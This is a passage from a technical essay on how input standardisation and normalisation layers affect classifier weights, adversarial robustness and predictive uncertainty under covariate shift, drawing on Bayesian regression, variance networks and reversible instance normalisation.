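Because the weights keep growing, the confidence figures depend on when training stops. If training stops at twice these lengths, the raw model classifies the point shifted by +1 correctly with 86% confidence, and the scaled model misclassifies it with 99.97% confidence. Longer training makes both models more confident without changing how either classifies this point.

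### When scaling makes no difference

In regression, the two solutions coincide once the data determine the weights, as Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge. If we add a third training point, (1, −0.1) labelled +1, only the weights (1, 0) fit all three points, so the penalty on each weight is irrelevant. Ordinary least squares with noisy labels also has a single best fit, provided the features aren't redundant, and rescaling the features only changes the units in which that fit is expressed.

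Maximum-margin classifiers are different, because examples far from the boundary don't determine the weights. Adding the points (3, 0.1) and (−3, −0.1), labelled +1 and −1, to the original pair gives four examples for two weights, yet the raw solution is still (0.990, 0.099) and the scaled solution is about (0.17, 8.3). The solution to a separable classification problem can therefore depend on scaling however much data there is. If the classes overlap, logistic regression without a penalty on the weights has a single best solution, and scaling again makes no difference to it.

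A penalty on large weights brings the sensitivity back, though it fades as the data accumulate. Larsson and Wallin derive the effect for ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ times the sum of squared weights. With uncorrelated features and noise-free labels, the fraction of the true weight that survives the penalty is

nσ² / (nσ² + λ) on raw features, and n / (n + λ) on standardised ones

where n is the number of examples. For a feature with standard deviation 0.1, 100 examples and a penalty of 10, the raw model keeps 9% of the true weight and the standardised model keeps 91%. With 100,000 examples both keep at least 99%. In this setting scaling looks like an improvement, since the feature really does matter and the raw model neglects it only because it varies little.

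Larsson and Wallin also show that the choice of scaling matters on real data. They fitted four datasets with the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. In one dataset, the five features with the largest weights after standardisation all had weights of zero when each feature was instead divided by its largest absolute value.

The argument so far assumes that training runs until it converges. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) proves that unequal variances slow the training of logistic regression and a two-layer linear network much as they slow linear regression. The weights on low-variance features are the ones delayed, and the delay grows with the squared ratio of the standard deviations, which is 100 in the example. If training on raw data stops early, the model will therefore underuse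 low-variance features, even when the data would have determined their weights with more training.

The effect of scaling also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which is widely used to train deep networks, sets each weight's step size based on the size of its recent gradients. When the model is trained from zero on the original two points with a squared loss, Adam moves both raw weights by equal amounts, to (0.91, 0.91). That model still classifies the point shifted by +1 correctly, but only just, with a logit of −0.09. Adam already removes part of gradient descent's bias against low-variance features, so input scaling has less of it left to remove.

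### Does subtracting the mean matter?

The derivation above only divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean as well can change the result, although Taghanaki and colleagues say it doesn't. With a single training example, the mean is the example itself, so centring turns every feature into zero and removes the constraint on the weights. The standard deviation is also zero, so one can't divide by it.

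Centring can matter with two examples as well. If the original points are shifted along the high-variance feature to (3, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with the same labels, the only weights that fit them without an offset are (0, 10). The model then relies entirely on the low-variance feature, even without scaling. Subtracting the means, 2 and 0, restores the original example and its raw solution of (0.990, 0.099). In this case, centring reduces the model's reliance on the low-variance feature much more than scaling would increase it.

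The weighted-norm result holds if the data are centred or the model has an unpenalised offset, which can absorb any change in the means. Most practical linear models have such an offset. The result does not hold for the equation w · xᵢ = yᵢ without either condition.

### Linear classifiers on handwritten digits

An earlier experiment shows the same effect on real images. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained linear support vector machines, a type of maximum-margin classifier, to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7 in MNIST. When they normalised each pixel separately before training, the test error was 1.2%, slightly lower than without normalisation. But when they converted the weights back to raw pixels, the pixels with the smallest nonzero variance dominated, and these were a few pixels at the edge of the image. Changing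 them could switch the predicted class without altering the digit.

The effect was more extreme with PCA whitening, which rotates the data into uncorrelated directions and scales each to unit variance. Some directions should have had no variance, but rounding errors gave them a tiny amount, which scaling magnified until it dominated the classifier. A change to the image with a length of around 10⁻¹⁸ was then enough to switch the class, although the test error was only 1.5%.

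Tanay and Griffin also explain why a low test error doesn't rule out heavy dependence on low-variance directions. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction, from 10% to 90% of a right angle, changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. Test images from the same source as the training data hardly vary in that direction, so test error can't show how heavily the classifier depends on it, though error on a shifted dataset might. As a simple precaution, Tanay and Griffin suggest rescaling a component only if its variance exceeds some minimum.

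This is good evidence for the weighted-norm account in linear models, though it concerns wrong answers, not the model's confidence in them. It also depends on scaling each pixel by its own standard deviation, whereas image networks more often use one mean and one standard deviation for each colour channel. Edge and central pixels then share the same constants, and the constants for red, green and blue are usually close together, so this scaling barely changes the relative weighting of different pixels in the norm. If scaling does push image networks towards low-variance features, the effect must come mostly from the hidden layers.

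### From inputs to hidden layers

Taghanaki and colleagues conjecture that batch normalisation does to hidden features what standardisation does to inputs. This is reasonable, because the layer gives every hidden feature unit variance before the next layer weights them. The derivation would apply directly if the earlier layers, γ and β were fixed and the next layer were linear. In a real network, though, the earlier layers train at the same time and determine which hidden features exist and how much they vary. The learned scale γ can also restore a feature's smaller spread.

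Cao and colleagues proved what happens in a case where the weights come before the normalisation. Their model first computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and batch normalisation then scales that sum:

f(x) = γ · (w · x) / √(average of (w · xᵢ)² over the training set)

This result assumes centred inputs and data for which some weight vector gives every training example the same margin. With a small enough learning rate and small initial weights, the model converges to a uniform margin rather than the maximum margin. Each update changes the weights only within the span of the training inputs. If the model starts within that span, the only direction that gives a uniform margin is that of the minimum-norm solution on *raw* features. In the two-feature example, the weights would therefore settle in the proportions (0.990, 0.099). Normalising a weighted sum doesn't reduce the weight norm needed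 to use low-variance features, because the layer never scales the features individually.

A uniform margin gives every training example a logit of the same size, and so the same confidence, however clear or ambiguous the example is. Galloway and colleagues raised a similar concern when they argued that batch normalisation blurs the difference between clear and ambiguous examples, but here the effect comes from the training process and doesn't require any loss of information. Minimising a squared loss on the same linear model would also give a uniform margin, so the effect isn't specific to batch normalisation.

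The evidence for deep networks is experimental. In *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency components, which carry broad shapes and shading, and high-frequency components, which carry fine detail. A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation made more use of both than one without it. They suggest that batch normalisation makes the scales of different signals more similar, while a network without it may not easily pick up high-frequency signals because these usually have a smaller magnitude.

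To test this idea, Wang and colleagues trained networks on the low-frequency components alone. If the idea is right, batch normalisation should help less without the small, high-frequency signals. It didn't always improve accuracy in these tests, and the benefit shrank as they removed more of the high frequencies. This fits the conjecture, although they did not measure the variances of the hidden features.

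They also found that networks trained only on high-frequency components generalised poorly to ordinary test images. These networks reached at least 94% accuracy on their training images but at most 20% on the test images, where guessing would give 10%. Networks trained only on low-frequency components scored between 62% and 77% on the same test images.

### The coloured squares

Taghanaki and colleagues illustrate their argument with images of two MNIST digits to which they added coloured squares. The squares correlate with the class, so a network can learn to recognise either the digit or the square. They compared networks with and without batch normalisation on four test sets. They chart the accuracies without stating the values, but report that the batch-normalised network failed on the "None" set, which has no squares. That network had evidently come to depend on the squares.

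The squares may not be low-variance features in the theory's sense. Larsson and Wallin give the variance of a binary feature as q − q², where q is the share of examples in which it equals 1. If a square appears in one of two equally large classes, q is one half for each of its pixels, which gives a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for any feature between 0 and 1. A pixel that belongs to the digit in a fifth of the images has a variance of only 0.16.

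The weighted norm would therefore penalise a weight on the square more than an equal weight on that digit pixel, whereas without scaling the two penalties are the same. If anything, the theory predicts that scaling moves the model slightly away from the squares. The square does vary little within a class, where it is always present or always absent. But standardisation divides by the spread across the whole training set, and batch normalisation divides by the spread across a batch that normally mixes the classes.

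The explanation could still hold in the network's hidden layers. A small square covers few pixels, so it might change some hidden features less than a digit does, and batch normalisation would then amplify those small changes. Confirming this would require measuring the variances of the hidden features. Without those measurements, the experiment shows that a batch-normalised network can depend on a shortcut that fails under shift, but not that it does so because the shortcut has low variance.

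### Non-robust features

Benz and colleagues attribute the fragility of batch-normalised networks to non-robust features, which they define by sensitivity to small perturbations, not by variance. Low-variance features are still natural candidates. In the two-feature example, a change of 0.2 moves the low-variance feature from one class's value to the other's, while the high-variance feature needs a change of 2.

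They trained similar networks without normalisation and with several kinds of it, then measured accuracy on clean images and on images with small adversarial perturbations. Each cell gives the clean accuracy, then the accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Normalisation | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 / 29.2 | 71.6 / 28.0 |
| Batch | 95.6 / 9.2 | 76.5 / 19.5 |
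| Layer | 90.4 / 7.2 | 71.1 / 17.4 |
| Instance | 93.4 / 10.8 | 68.0 / 13.7 |
| Group | 92.6 / 6.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 |

Every kind of normalisation lowered accuracy under attack, including those that did not improve clean accuracy. Layer normalisation divides all the features of an input by the same number, so it doesn't enlarge the low-variance ones relative to the rest, yet on CIFAR-10 it did slightly more damage than batch normalisation. Normalisation must therefore also make networks fragile in some way that doesn't depend on enlarging low-variance features.

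Benz and colleagues tested this more directly with images altered so that only non-robust features indicated the label. Without batch normalisation, a ResNet-18 trained on these images stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. With batch normalisation, it began to learn after about 25 passes through the data. In another dataset, robust features indicated one class and non-robust features a different one. The network with batch normalisation relied on the robust features at first, with its predictions matching their class about 80% of the time at the peak, and then switched largely to the non-robust ones. The network without it relied on the robust features throughout.

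These experiments come closer than the coloured squares to showing that batch normalisation changes which features a network learns. To check whether it does so only by helping the network train better, Benz and colleagues used Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights that lets a residual network train without normalisation. Clean accuracy was about the same as with batch normalisation, but the network with batch normalisation responded less consistently to small changes in the input. They take this as a sign that it relies more on non-robust features.

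How much this matters under covariate shift depends on the type of corruption. VGG16 networks without normalisation performed better under noise, while those with normalisation performed better under fog and reduced contrast. Benz and colleagues suggest that this is because noise mainly disturbs non-robust features, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly disturb robust ones. This matches the two-feature example, in which the scaled model does worse when the low-variance feature shifts and better when the high-variance feature shifts. Benz and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so a link to overconfidence still has to be argued from the theory.

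### Could low-variance features make a model more robust?

Haldar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that networks are fragile because they learn low-variance features too little. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. Having a beak varies much less, but it separates the remaining cases. Gradient descent learns the weight on the beak more slowly than the weight on wing length. The training error can look negligible long before the model has learned to use the beak properly, and until then the decision boundary runs too close to some of the data.

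If Haldar and colleagues are right, a network should become more robust when it trains long after its accuracy levels off. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST (a similar collection of clothing images) for 1,000 passes through the data. Accuracy on clean images stayed at nearly 100% on MNIST and about 95% on FashionMNIST, while accuracy under attack kept rising. It rose faster with a second-order optimiser, which takes larger steps in directions where the loss curves gently, as it does for low-variance features. With that optimiser, accuracy under a strong attack reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. An earlier MNIST network with ordinary training reached 3.5% under an attack of the same strength.

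Part of this gain may be an artefact. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, and a network trained until its loss is almost zero can have gradients too small to guide the attack, even if damaging perturbations exist. Attacks that don't rely on the gradient of this loss would help to show how much of the gain is real.

On this view, standardisation should make a model more robust because it speeds up the learning of low-variance features. Whether it does must depend on the feature. A beak is a more reliable sign of a bird than a stray value in an edge pixel, wherever the picture was taken, but variance alone can't distinguish them. But when Haldar and colleagues added batch normalisation to their networks, longer training no longer improved accuracy under attack. They attribute this to the uniform margin that Cao and colleagues derived, which doesn't keep the boundary as far as possible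 from the nearest examples.

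## Predicted variance when inputs have been scaled

In the two-feature example, the scaled model was wrong with 98% confidence, but it used only one of the many weight vectors that fit the data. A Bayesian model uses all of them, weighted by plausibility, and measures how much their predictions differ. Other networks output a variance with each prediction. Both kinds of model could in principle give higher uncertainty on shifted inputs, and scaling affects them differently than it affects an ordinary model.

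### Bayesian linear regression

The model starts with a prior, a distribution over weights before any data. Here each weight has mean zero and variance 1/α, and the labels carry noise of variance 1/β. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, give the predictive variance at a new input x* as

Var(y* | x*) = 1/β + x*ᵀ Λ⁻¹ x*, where Λ = βXᵀX + αI

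The first term is the noise. The second measures how much the prediction at x* varies across plausible weight vectors. It depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels.

Using the same prior for every scaled weight implies a wider prior on the raw weights of low-variance features. If the weight vⱼ on a scaled feature has prior variance 1, the equivalent raw weight wⱼ = vⱼ/σⱼ has prior variance 1/σⱼ², which is 100 for a feature with standard deviation σⱼ = 0.1.

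The training points were (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), labelled +1 and −1. With unit prior variance and noise tending to zero, the predictive variance is the squared distance from the new input to the line through the training points. Raising the low-variance feature of the negative point by 1 gives (−1, 0.9), which lies 0.995 from the line, so the variance is 0.99. After scaling, the same point is (−1, 9) and lies 7.07 from the line, so the variance is 50.

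The table adds a shift in the high-variance feature. The correct value is −1 throughout, and the last column divides the error by the model's predictive standard deviation.

| Shift of the negative point | Features | Prediction | Predictive variance | Error in predictive standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance feature +1 | Raw | −0.90 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Low-variance feature +1 | Scaled | +4.00 | 50 | 0.7 |
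| High-variance feature +1.5 | Raw | +0.49 | 0.022 | 10 |
| High-variance feature +1.5 | Scaled | −0.25 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Scaling therefore makes the point estimate more confident in its wrong predictions and the Bayesian model more uncertain. Without scaling, the Bayesian model badly misestimates its own uncertainty when the high-variance feature shifts.

The extra variance reduces the scaled classifier's overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. If we treat the predictions as logits and average the resulting probabilities over the weights, the classifier's confidence at the point shifted by +1 falls from 98% to about 71%, and its classification is still wrong. Over equally common shifts of +1 and −1, its mean confidence is about 75% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap half as large as with the single weight vector.

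The general claim can't hold for every model that receives scaled inputs, because the scaled features still contain evidence of the shift, and a model that averages over weights responds to it.

### When scaling lowers the predictive variance

The comparison depends on the units of the raw features. In units a hundred times smaller, the training points become (100, 10) and (−100, −10). The raw model's variance at the shifted point rises to 9,900 because a unit prior on raw weights is much wider in those units. The scaled model's variance stays at 50.

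The comparison is fairer if the raw prior is chosen so that both models' prior predictions have the same typical size on the training inputs. This requires a prior variance of about 2 in the original units, which gives the raw model a predictive variance of about 2 at the shifted point, still far below 50. But scaling then narrows the prior on the high-variance feature's weight (a variance of 1 instead of 2). If the data don't determine that weight, which can happen when there are more features than examples, scaling reduces the model's predictive uncertainty when that feature shifts.

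With enough data, the prior stops mattering. Adding the point (1, −0.1), labelled +1, determines both weights, and as the noise tends to zero, the predictive variance tends to zero everywhere, with or without scaling. This includes distant inputs, because the model assumes a linear relationship in both cases.

### Bayesian neural networks and directions without variation

In neural networks, averaging over weights can make predictions less accurate. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain an earlier result on CIFAR-10. A Bayesian ResNet-20 had beaten an ordinary one by more than 5 percentage points on clean images, but under the heaviest pixelation its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

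Their explanation uses the corner pixels of MNIST, which are black in every training image. The weights on these pixels never affect a training prediction, so the data don't constrain them and the Bayesian model draws them at random from the prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, those random weights affect the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives the corner weights to zero, so the resulting network ignores the corners.

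The same argument applies to any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, such as the difference between two features that are always equal. In a linear model, the random contributions cancel on average and only increase the predictive variance. They don't cancel in a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so the average prediction changes too. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this pattern on MNIST. When they added noise along the 50 directions with the least variance in the training data, the Bayesian network lost accuracy while the ordinary one lost hardly any. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variance.

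Every experiment used inputs normalised with training-set statistics, so none tested whether scaling contributes. Scaling each feature separately can't remove a direction in which the training data don't vary, because features that always move together still do so afterwards. But an ordinary network doesn't respond to shifts at right angles to the training data, and scaling changes which shifts those are because it doesn't preserve angles. In the two-feature example, a shift in the low-variance feature is at 84° to the line through the training points before scaling and 45° after, so the raw model barely responds to it and the scaled model responds strongly.

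Bayesian versions of small convolutional networks were less accurate than ordinary ones under most CIFAR-10 corruptions, but their calibration error was lower on average. This resembles the scaled model in the example, which predicts less accurately but with less confidence. Under the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, however, the Bayesian networks were also worse calibrated than the ordinary ones, and under heavy corruption in general they were much worse calibrated than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks.

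### A prior that follows the data's covariance

As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov for the first layer's weights. Its covariance is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α now sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. Weights along a direction in which the training inputs don't vary therefore have a prior variance of only ε.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, contrast EmpCov with an older prior, Zellner's g-prior, whose covariance is proportional to Σ⁻¹. The g-prior favours larger weights on low-variance directions, so that every direction has the same influence on the output. When features are uncorrelated, standardising the inputs and giving every weight the same prior does this too, so EmpCov has the opposite effect to standardisation. Wang and Aitchison suspect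 that the g-prior suits informative features with very different scales, and that EmpCov suits images, whose low-variance directions are probably uninformative.

In the two-feature example, EmpCov restores the prediction of −0.90 at the point shifted by +1 and cuts the predictive variance to almost zero. The prediction improves because the model becomes more confident that the shift is irrelevant. If the label did depend on the direction of the shift, the prediction would be wrong and its variance would still be almost zero.

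EmpCov helped in most of the corruption tests. It raised accuracy for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, particularly under noise. It was also the only Bayesian variant whose calibration consistently matched the ensemble's on CIFAR-10. Under reduced contrast, though, the Bayesian network was still less accurate than an ordinary one.

EmpCov didn't help when Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels that perfectly indicated the class to the MNIST training images and then tested without them. It lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% for a fully connected network and left it unchanged at about 64% for a convolutional one. The added pixels dominated the highest-variance directions, so the prior allowed large weights on them. This supports the doubt about the coloured squares, since a shortcut can be a high-variance feature.

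### Matching the covariance at prediction time

EmpCov changes only the first layer and requires new training. Wang and Aitchison's own method, ShiftMatch, leaves the trained weights alone and adjusts the activations of a test batch at every layer:

adjusted activations = (H − M_test) · C_test^(−1/2) · C_train^(1/2) + M_train

Here H is the batch's activations, M their means and C their covariance matrices. After each layer, the batch has the same mean and covariance as the training data. Prediction-time batch normalisation adjusts only the mean and variance of each channel, whereas ShiftMatch also corrects correlations between positions in an image. With unlimited data, ShiftMatch would undo a Gaussian blur exactly.

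The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, under the heaviest corruptions of CIFAR-10-C.

| Predictor | Channel means and variances only | ShiftMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Bayesian network | 21.9 | 24.6 |

The Bayesian network gains about twice as much as the ensemble, as one would expect if its random weights were amplifying the shift. Matching means and variances alone achieves most of the improvement.

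Calibration improved less clearly than accuracy. ShiftMatch had the highest accuracy, but an unadjusted ensemble had the lowest calibration error. Wang and Aitchison warn that calibration errors are hard to compare when accuracies differ so much, partly because a more accurate model has few predictions in the middle confidence bins.

ShiftMatch also removes any change in the batch's mean and covariance that might have helped the model detect a shift. Surprisingly, the Bayesian network's confidence still separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones about as well as before or better. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score went from 0.851 to 0.848 for CIFAR-100 images and from 0.874 to 0.920 for house numbers. But the method needs a batch of test inputs with similar corruption. When half the batch was clean, it still raised accuracy, but by less.

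### Making variance depend on distance from the data

EmpCov and ShiftMatch mainly improve the prediction, while density uncertainty layers make each layer's variance depend on how unusual its input is. Park and Blei took this idea from the regression formula above, whose second term is proportional to an "energy".

E(x) = ½ xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

where Σ is the estimated covariance of the training inputs, slightly enlarged by the prior. For uncorrelated features, the energy is half the sum of the squared features, each measured in training-set standard deviations.

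A density uncertainty layer fits such an energy to its own training inputs and adds random noise to its output. For an input h, the noise has variance γE(h) + b, where γ and b are learned during training. Multiplying a feature by a constant leaves the fitted energy unchanged, because the fitted Σ rescales to match. Fixed standardisation therefore can't remove this cue, although per-input normalisation before the layer would remove any difference in amplitude.

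On clean CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-14 with the layers had a calibration error of 0.004, compared with 0.013 for the best alternative. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 0.011 and 0.041. The advantage nearly disappeared on a larger network, where the CIFAR-10 errors were 0.010 and 0.011.

The evidence under shift is more limited. Park and Blei tested whether networks trained on CIFAR could recognise house numbers as unfamiliar. On the same kind of score as above, the layers reached 0.893 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.800 after CIFAR-100, against 0.880 and 0.681 for the best alternative. But house numbers don't belong to any CIFAR class, so this isn't covariate shift. Park and Blei also used the energy to detect these images, while the other methods used confidence, so the result doesn't show that confidence falls appropriately.

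The detector flags unusually low energy as well as unusually high energy. That matters because unfamiliar inputs often produce smaller feature vectors than familiar ones, and the layer's variance formula then gives less uncertainty. With a Gaussian energy, the centre of the data also counts as safe even when no data lie there. In a one-dimensional test with training inputs between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4, the network's uncertainty still rose in the empty middle. The input layer's energy is lowest there, so the extra uncertainty must have come from the hidden layer.

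Distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to error. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* gives the example of logistic regression with one feature. A model trained on inputs clustered around the boundary between the classes can still classify distant inputs well, while one trained only on inputs at the extremes may fail in the middle because it never learned where the boundary lies.

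The paper's method, VIDS, lets the new input change the prior over weights. For a yes-or-no question, the prior multiplies each weight vector's plausibility by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes" those weights give for the new input. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.018 when p is about 0.982 (a logit of 4), so weights that give the confident answer become about fourteen times less plausible relative to undecided ones. The training labels outweigh the factor where they determine the prediction, so it has more effect on inputs for which the labels leave the prediction open.

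The paper motivates the method with a low-variance feature. If a feature hardly varies in training, its effect is almost indistinguishable from a constant offset, so both large and small weights on it fit the data. These weights give different predictions when the feature takes a new value.

VIDS avoids a separate calculation for every input by training a second network. This network takes summaries of the training set and the new input and outputs a distribution over the main network's last-layer weights. VIDS simulates shifts by drawing small random samples from the training data. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under shift, on synthetic and real data.

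### Uncertainty from batch statistics

Batch normalisation can supply a predictive variance without a prior over the network's weights. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018) observed that the batch mean and variance change randomly between training steps, and treated them as the uncertain quantities of an approximate Bayesian model. Their method, Monte Carlo batch normalisation, therefore repeats a prediction with the statistics of different training batches. For regression, they add a constant noise variance to the variance of the predictions.

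A single normally distributed feature illustrates how this responds to a shift. Suppose the new value lies z training-set standard deviations from the mean. Over random batches of size m, the variance of the normalised value is approximately

(1 + z²/2) / m

For batches of 32, the standard deviation is 0.18 at the training mean and 1.14 at nine standard deviations from it. The uncertainty grows with distance from the mean, much as in Bayesian regression. It shrinks as the batch grows, which is consistent with the failure that *On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* reports with larger batches.

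The batches must come from the training data, because statistics from a shifted batch would bring z back towards zero and remove the signal. Teye and colleagues use training batches of the original size for a different reason, to make the statistics vary exactly as they did during training. The link to Bayesian inference is approximate. With the usual penalty on large weights, their derivation requires uncorrelated units, batch normalisation in every layer, no learned scale or offset, and large batches and datasets.

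### Networks that predict the noise variance

A variance network estimates the noise from the input, usually alongside a second network that predicts the mean. Training minimises the average of

(y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ log σ²(x)

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the observed error, and the second penalises one that is needlessly large. Standardising the inputs doesn't prevent the network from learning σ²(x), because the original x is recoverable. If the targets are standardised too, one multiplies the predicted variance by the square of their standard deviation to return to the original units. (Forecasting models that normalise each input separately need a different multiplier for each.)

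*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) shows that predicted variance can still be unreliable. In its example, the targets follow x·sin(x) with noise variance 0.09(1 + x²), for inputs between 0 and 10. The mean network fitted the curve almost perfectly. The variance network substantially underestimated the noise within that range, and its estimate did not increase outside it, where the mean predictions were poor.

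Nothing in the training loss requires it to increase there, because the loss contains no examples outside the range. Even a perfect estimate of the noise would not include the error in the mean. Detlefsen and colleagues therefore blend the network's estimate with a fixed variance η:

σ²(x) = (1 − ν(δ)) · σ²_network(x) + ν(δ) · η

Here δ is the distance from x to the nearest of a set of points representing the training data, and ν rises from about 0 to 1 as δ grows. For a distant input, the variance is η regardless of what the network predicts.

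This remedy depends on input scaling because it uses straight-line distance. In the two-feature example, with the training points as the representatives, the point shifted by +1 is 1.0 from the nearest training point before scaling and 8.2 after. The training points are 2.0 or 2.8 apart after scaling. Standardisation therefore makes this model much more likely to give the shifted point high uncertainty.

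They combined the blend with changes that address the underestimate, such as drawing each training batch from neighbouring inputs and replacing the single variance estimate with a distribution. The combined method gave the highest likelihood to held-out targets on 10 of 13 standard regression datasets, and the plain variance network gave the lowest on all 13. In a breakdown on four datasets, most of the gain came from the neighbouring batches and the distribution over variances. These two changes mainly help within the range of the data, so the results provide little evidence about the blend's value under covariate shift.

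### Normalising the residuals

Variance networks can also overestimate the noise. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, show that the value of σ² that minimises the loss above equals the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction. This is compatible with the underestimate that Detlefsen and colleagues found, because the residuals (the differences between targets and predictions) are too large when the mean network misses part of the pattern and too small when it fits the noise.

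One method separates noise from prediction error by modelling the noise in each example as eᵢ · s(xᵢ), where s(x) is the standard deviation at that input and eᵢ is a standardised residual. After each training step, it rescales the eᵢ to have zero mean and unit variance. Rescaling over the whole dataset at once can give the wrong s(x).

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half. In the correct solution, s is 1 for the first half and 3 for the second, and the standardised residuals have unit variance in each half. But s could also be 2.24 everywhere, with residual variances of 0.2 and 1.8. These average to 1, and the products eᵢ · s(xᵢ) are unchanged. Both solutions therefore satisfy the normalisation rule, even though the constant s gives no information about how the noise depends on the input.

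Segmented normalisation removes this ambiguity. It sorts the examples by input, divides them into segments and normalises the residuals within each, so any difference in spread between segments has to appear in s(x). In tests with ten segments and noise that grew with the input, the full method estimated the noise variance more accurately than the usual loss in seven of eight settings. Zhang, Ma and colleagues did not run the same method with normalisation over the whole dataset, so they did not measure how much the segments contributed.

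## Models that normalise each input by its own mean and variance

Many forecasting models scale each input by its own mean and standard deviation, which makes inputs that differ only in level and amplitude identical. Standardisation with fixed constants preserves those differences, so evidence of a shift stays in the data. Unlike layer normalisation, the usual forecasting method then restores the mean and scale in the prediction, so the model's uncertainty depends on the amplitude of its input.

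### Reversible instance normalisation

A forecaster receives a window of past values, such as a week of electricity use, and predicts the values that follow. If demand has doubled since training, the training-set mean and standard deviation no longer suit the data. Kim, Kim and colleagues addressed this problem in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (2022). Their method computes the mean μₓ and standard deviation σₓ of each window, scales the window, and reverses the scaling on the network's output:

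x̃ = (x − μₓ) / σₓ, and then ŷ = μₓ + σₓ · f(x̃)

The original version also has a learned scale and offset, which are the same for every window. The network f receives the same input for the windows 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, 40, 60, 80, as it would after layer normalisation. If f outputs 2.24 for both, the forecast is 10 for the first window and 100 for the second.

This can greatly improve accuracy. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* trained the same transformer with different kinds of scaling and tested it on dates and users that were absent from training. When the model predicted 24 values of electricity use from the previous 168, the mean squared error was 23.55 with training-set constants and 0.93 with reversible normalisation. On road traffic, where the training and test data differed little, reversible normalisation raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30. The learned scale and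 offset made almost no difference on any dataset.

The paper also illustrates how the method can fail, using a signal that rises until it reaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 100. The window 2, 4, 6, 8 continues to 10, while 94, 96, 98, 100 stays at 100. After scaling, the network receives the same input for both windows, but the correct scaled outputs are 2.24 and 1.34.

If the two cases are equally common in training, the best single output lies halfway between them. The forecasts are then 9 and 101, and both are wrong by 1. A network that also predicts a variance would learn a standard deviation of 1, which matches the error. On data like the training data, the missing information behaves like noise and needn't cause overconfidence.

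Scaling each input by its own mean and variance can make a network overconfident under covariate shift. If only 1% of the training windows end at the ceiling, the network learns to predict that the rise will continue, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If every window then ends at the ceiling in use, it forecasts 102 instead of 100, an error of ten predictive standard deviations. The network can't lower its confidence because, after scaling, these windows are identical to the ones on which it was nearly always right.

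### Why predicted spread follows input spread

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepBooTS*, analysed how a change in the spread of the inputs affects the forecasts. Multiplying a window's deviations from its mean by c leaves x̃ unchanged and multiplies σₓ by c, so the forecast's distance from the window mean is also multiplied by c. Liang and colleagues conclude that the variance of the forecasts grows by a factor of about c².

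They use this result to argue for averaging several predictors. If the errors of L predictors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (L − 1)ρ) / L, which is 0.55 for ten predictors with a correlation of 0.5. Averaging doesn't remove the factor c², so tripling the input spread still multiplies the variance by nine.

The analysis concerns how much forecasts vary from one input to another, not the uncertainty that a model states, and the experiments in *DeepBooTS* measure accuracy. But the same algebra applies to stated uncertainty. If a network outputs a variance v(x̃) in scaled units, then in the original units

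predictive variance = σₓ² · v(x̃)

A window with ten times the amplitude therefore gets a hundred times the predictive variance. Contrary to the general claim about scaling, the model's uncertainty does respond to the variance of its input. But the response is fixed in advance, and it's correct only where the errors grow in proportion to the amplitude.

Suppose instead that the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 at every amplitude, and that the training windows have a standard deviation of about 20. The network learns to predict an error standard deviation of 0.05 in scaled units. When the scaling is reversed, this becomes 0.1 for a similarly shaped window with a standard deviation of 2, which is a tenth of the true value, and 10 for one with a standard deviation of 200, which is ten times the true value. The model therefore becomes overconfident when inputs become less variable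 and underconfident when they become more variable. *NoRIN* (2026) notes that several successors to reversible instance normalisation also only shift and scale the data linearly. Where they reverse the scaling in the same way, predicted variance again grows with the square of the scale.

### A machine that is about to start

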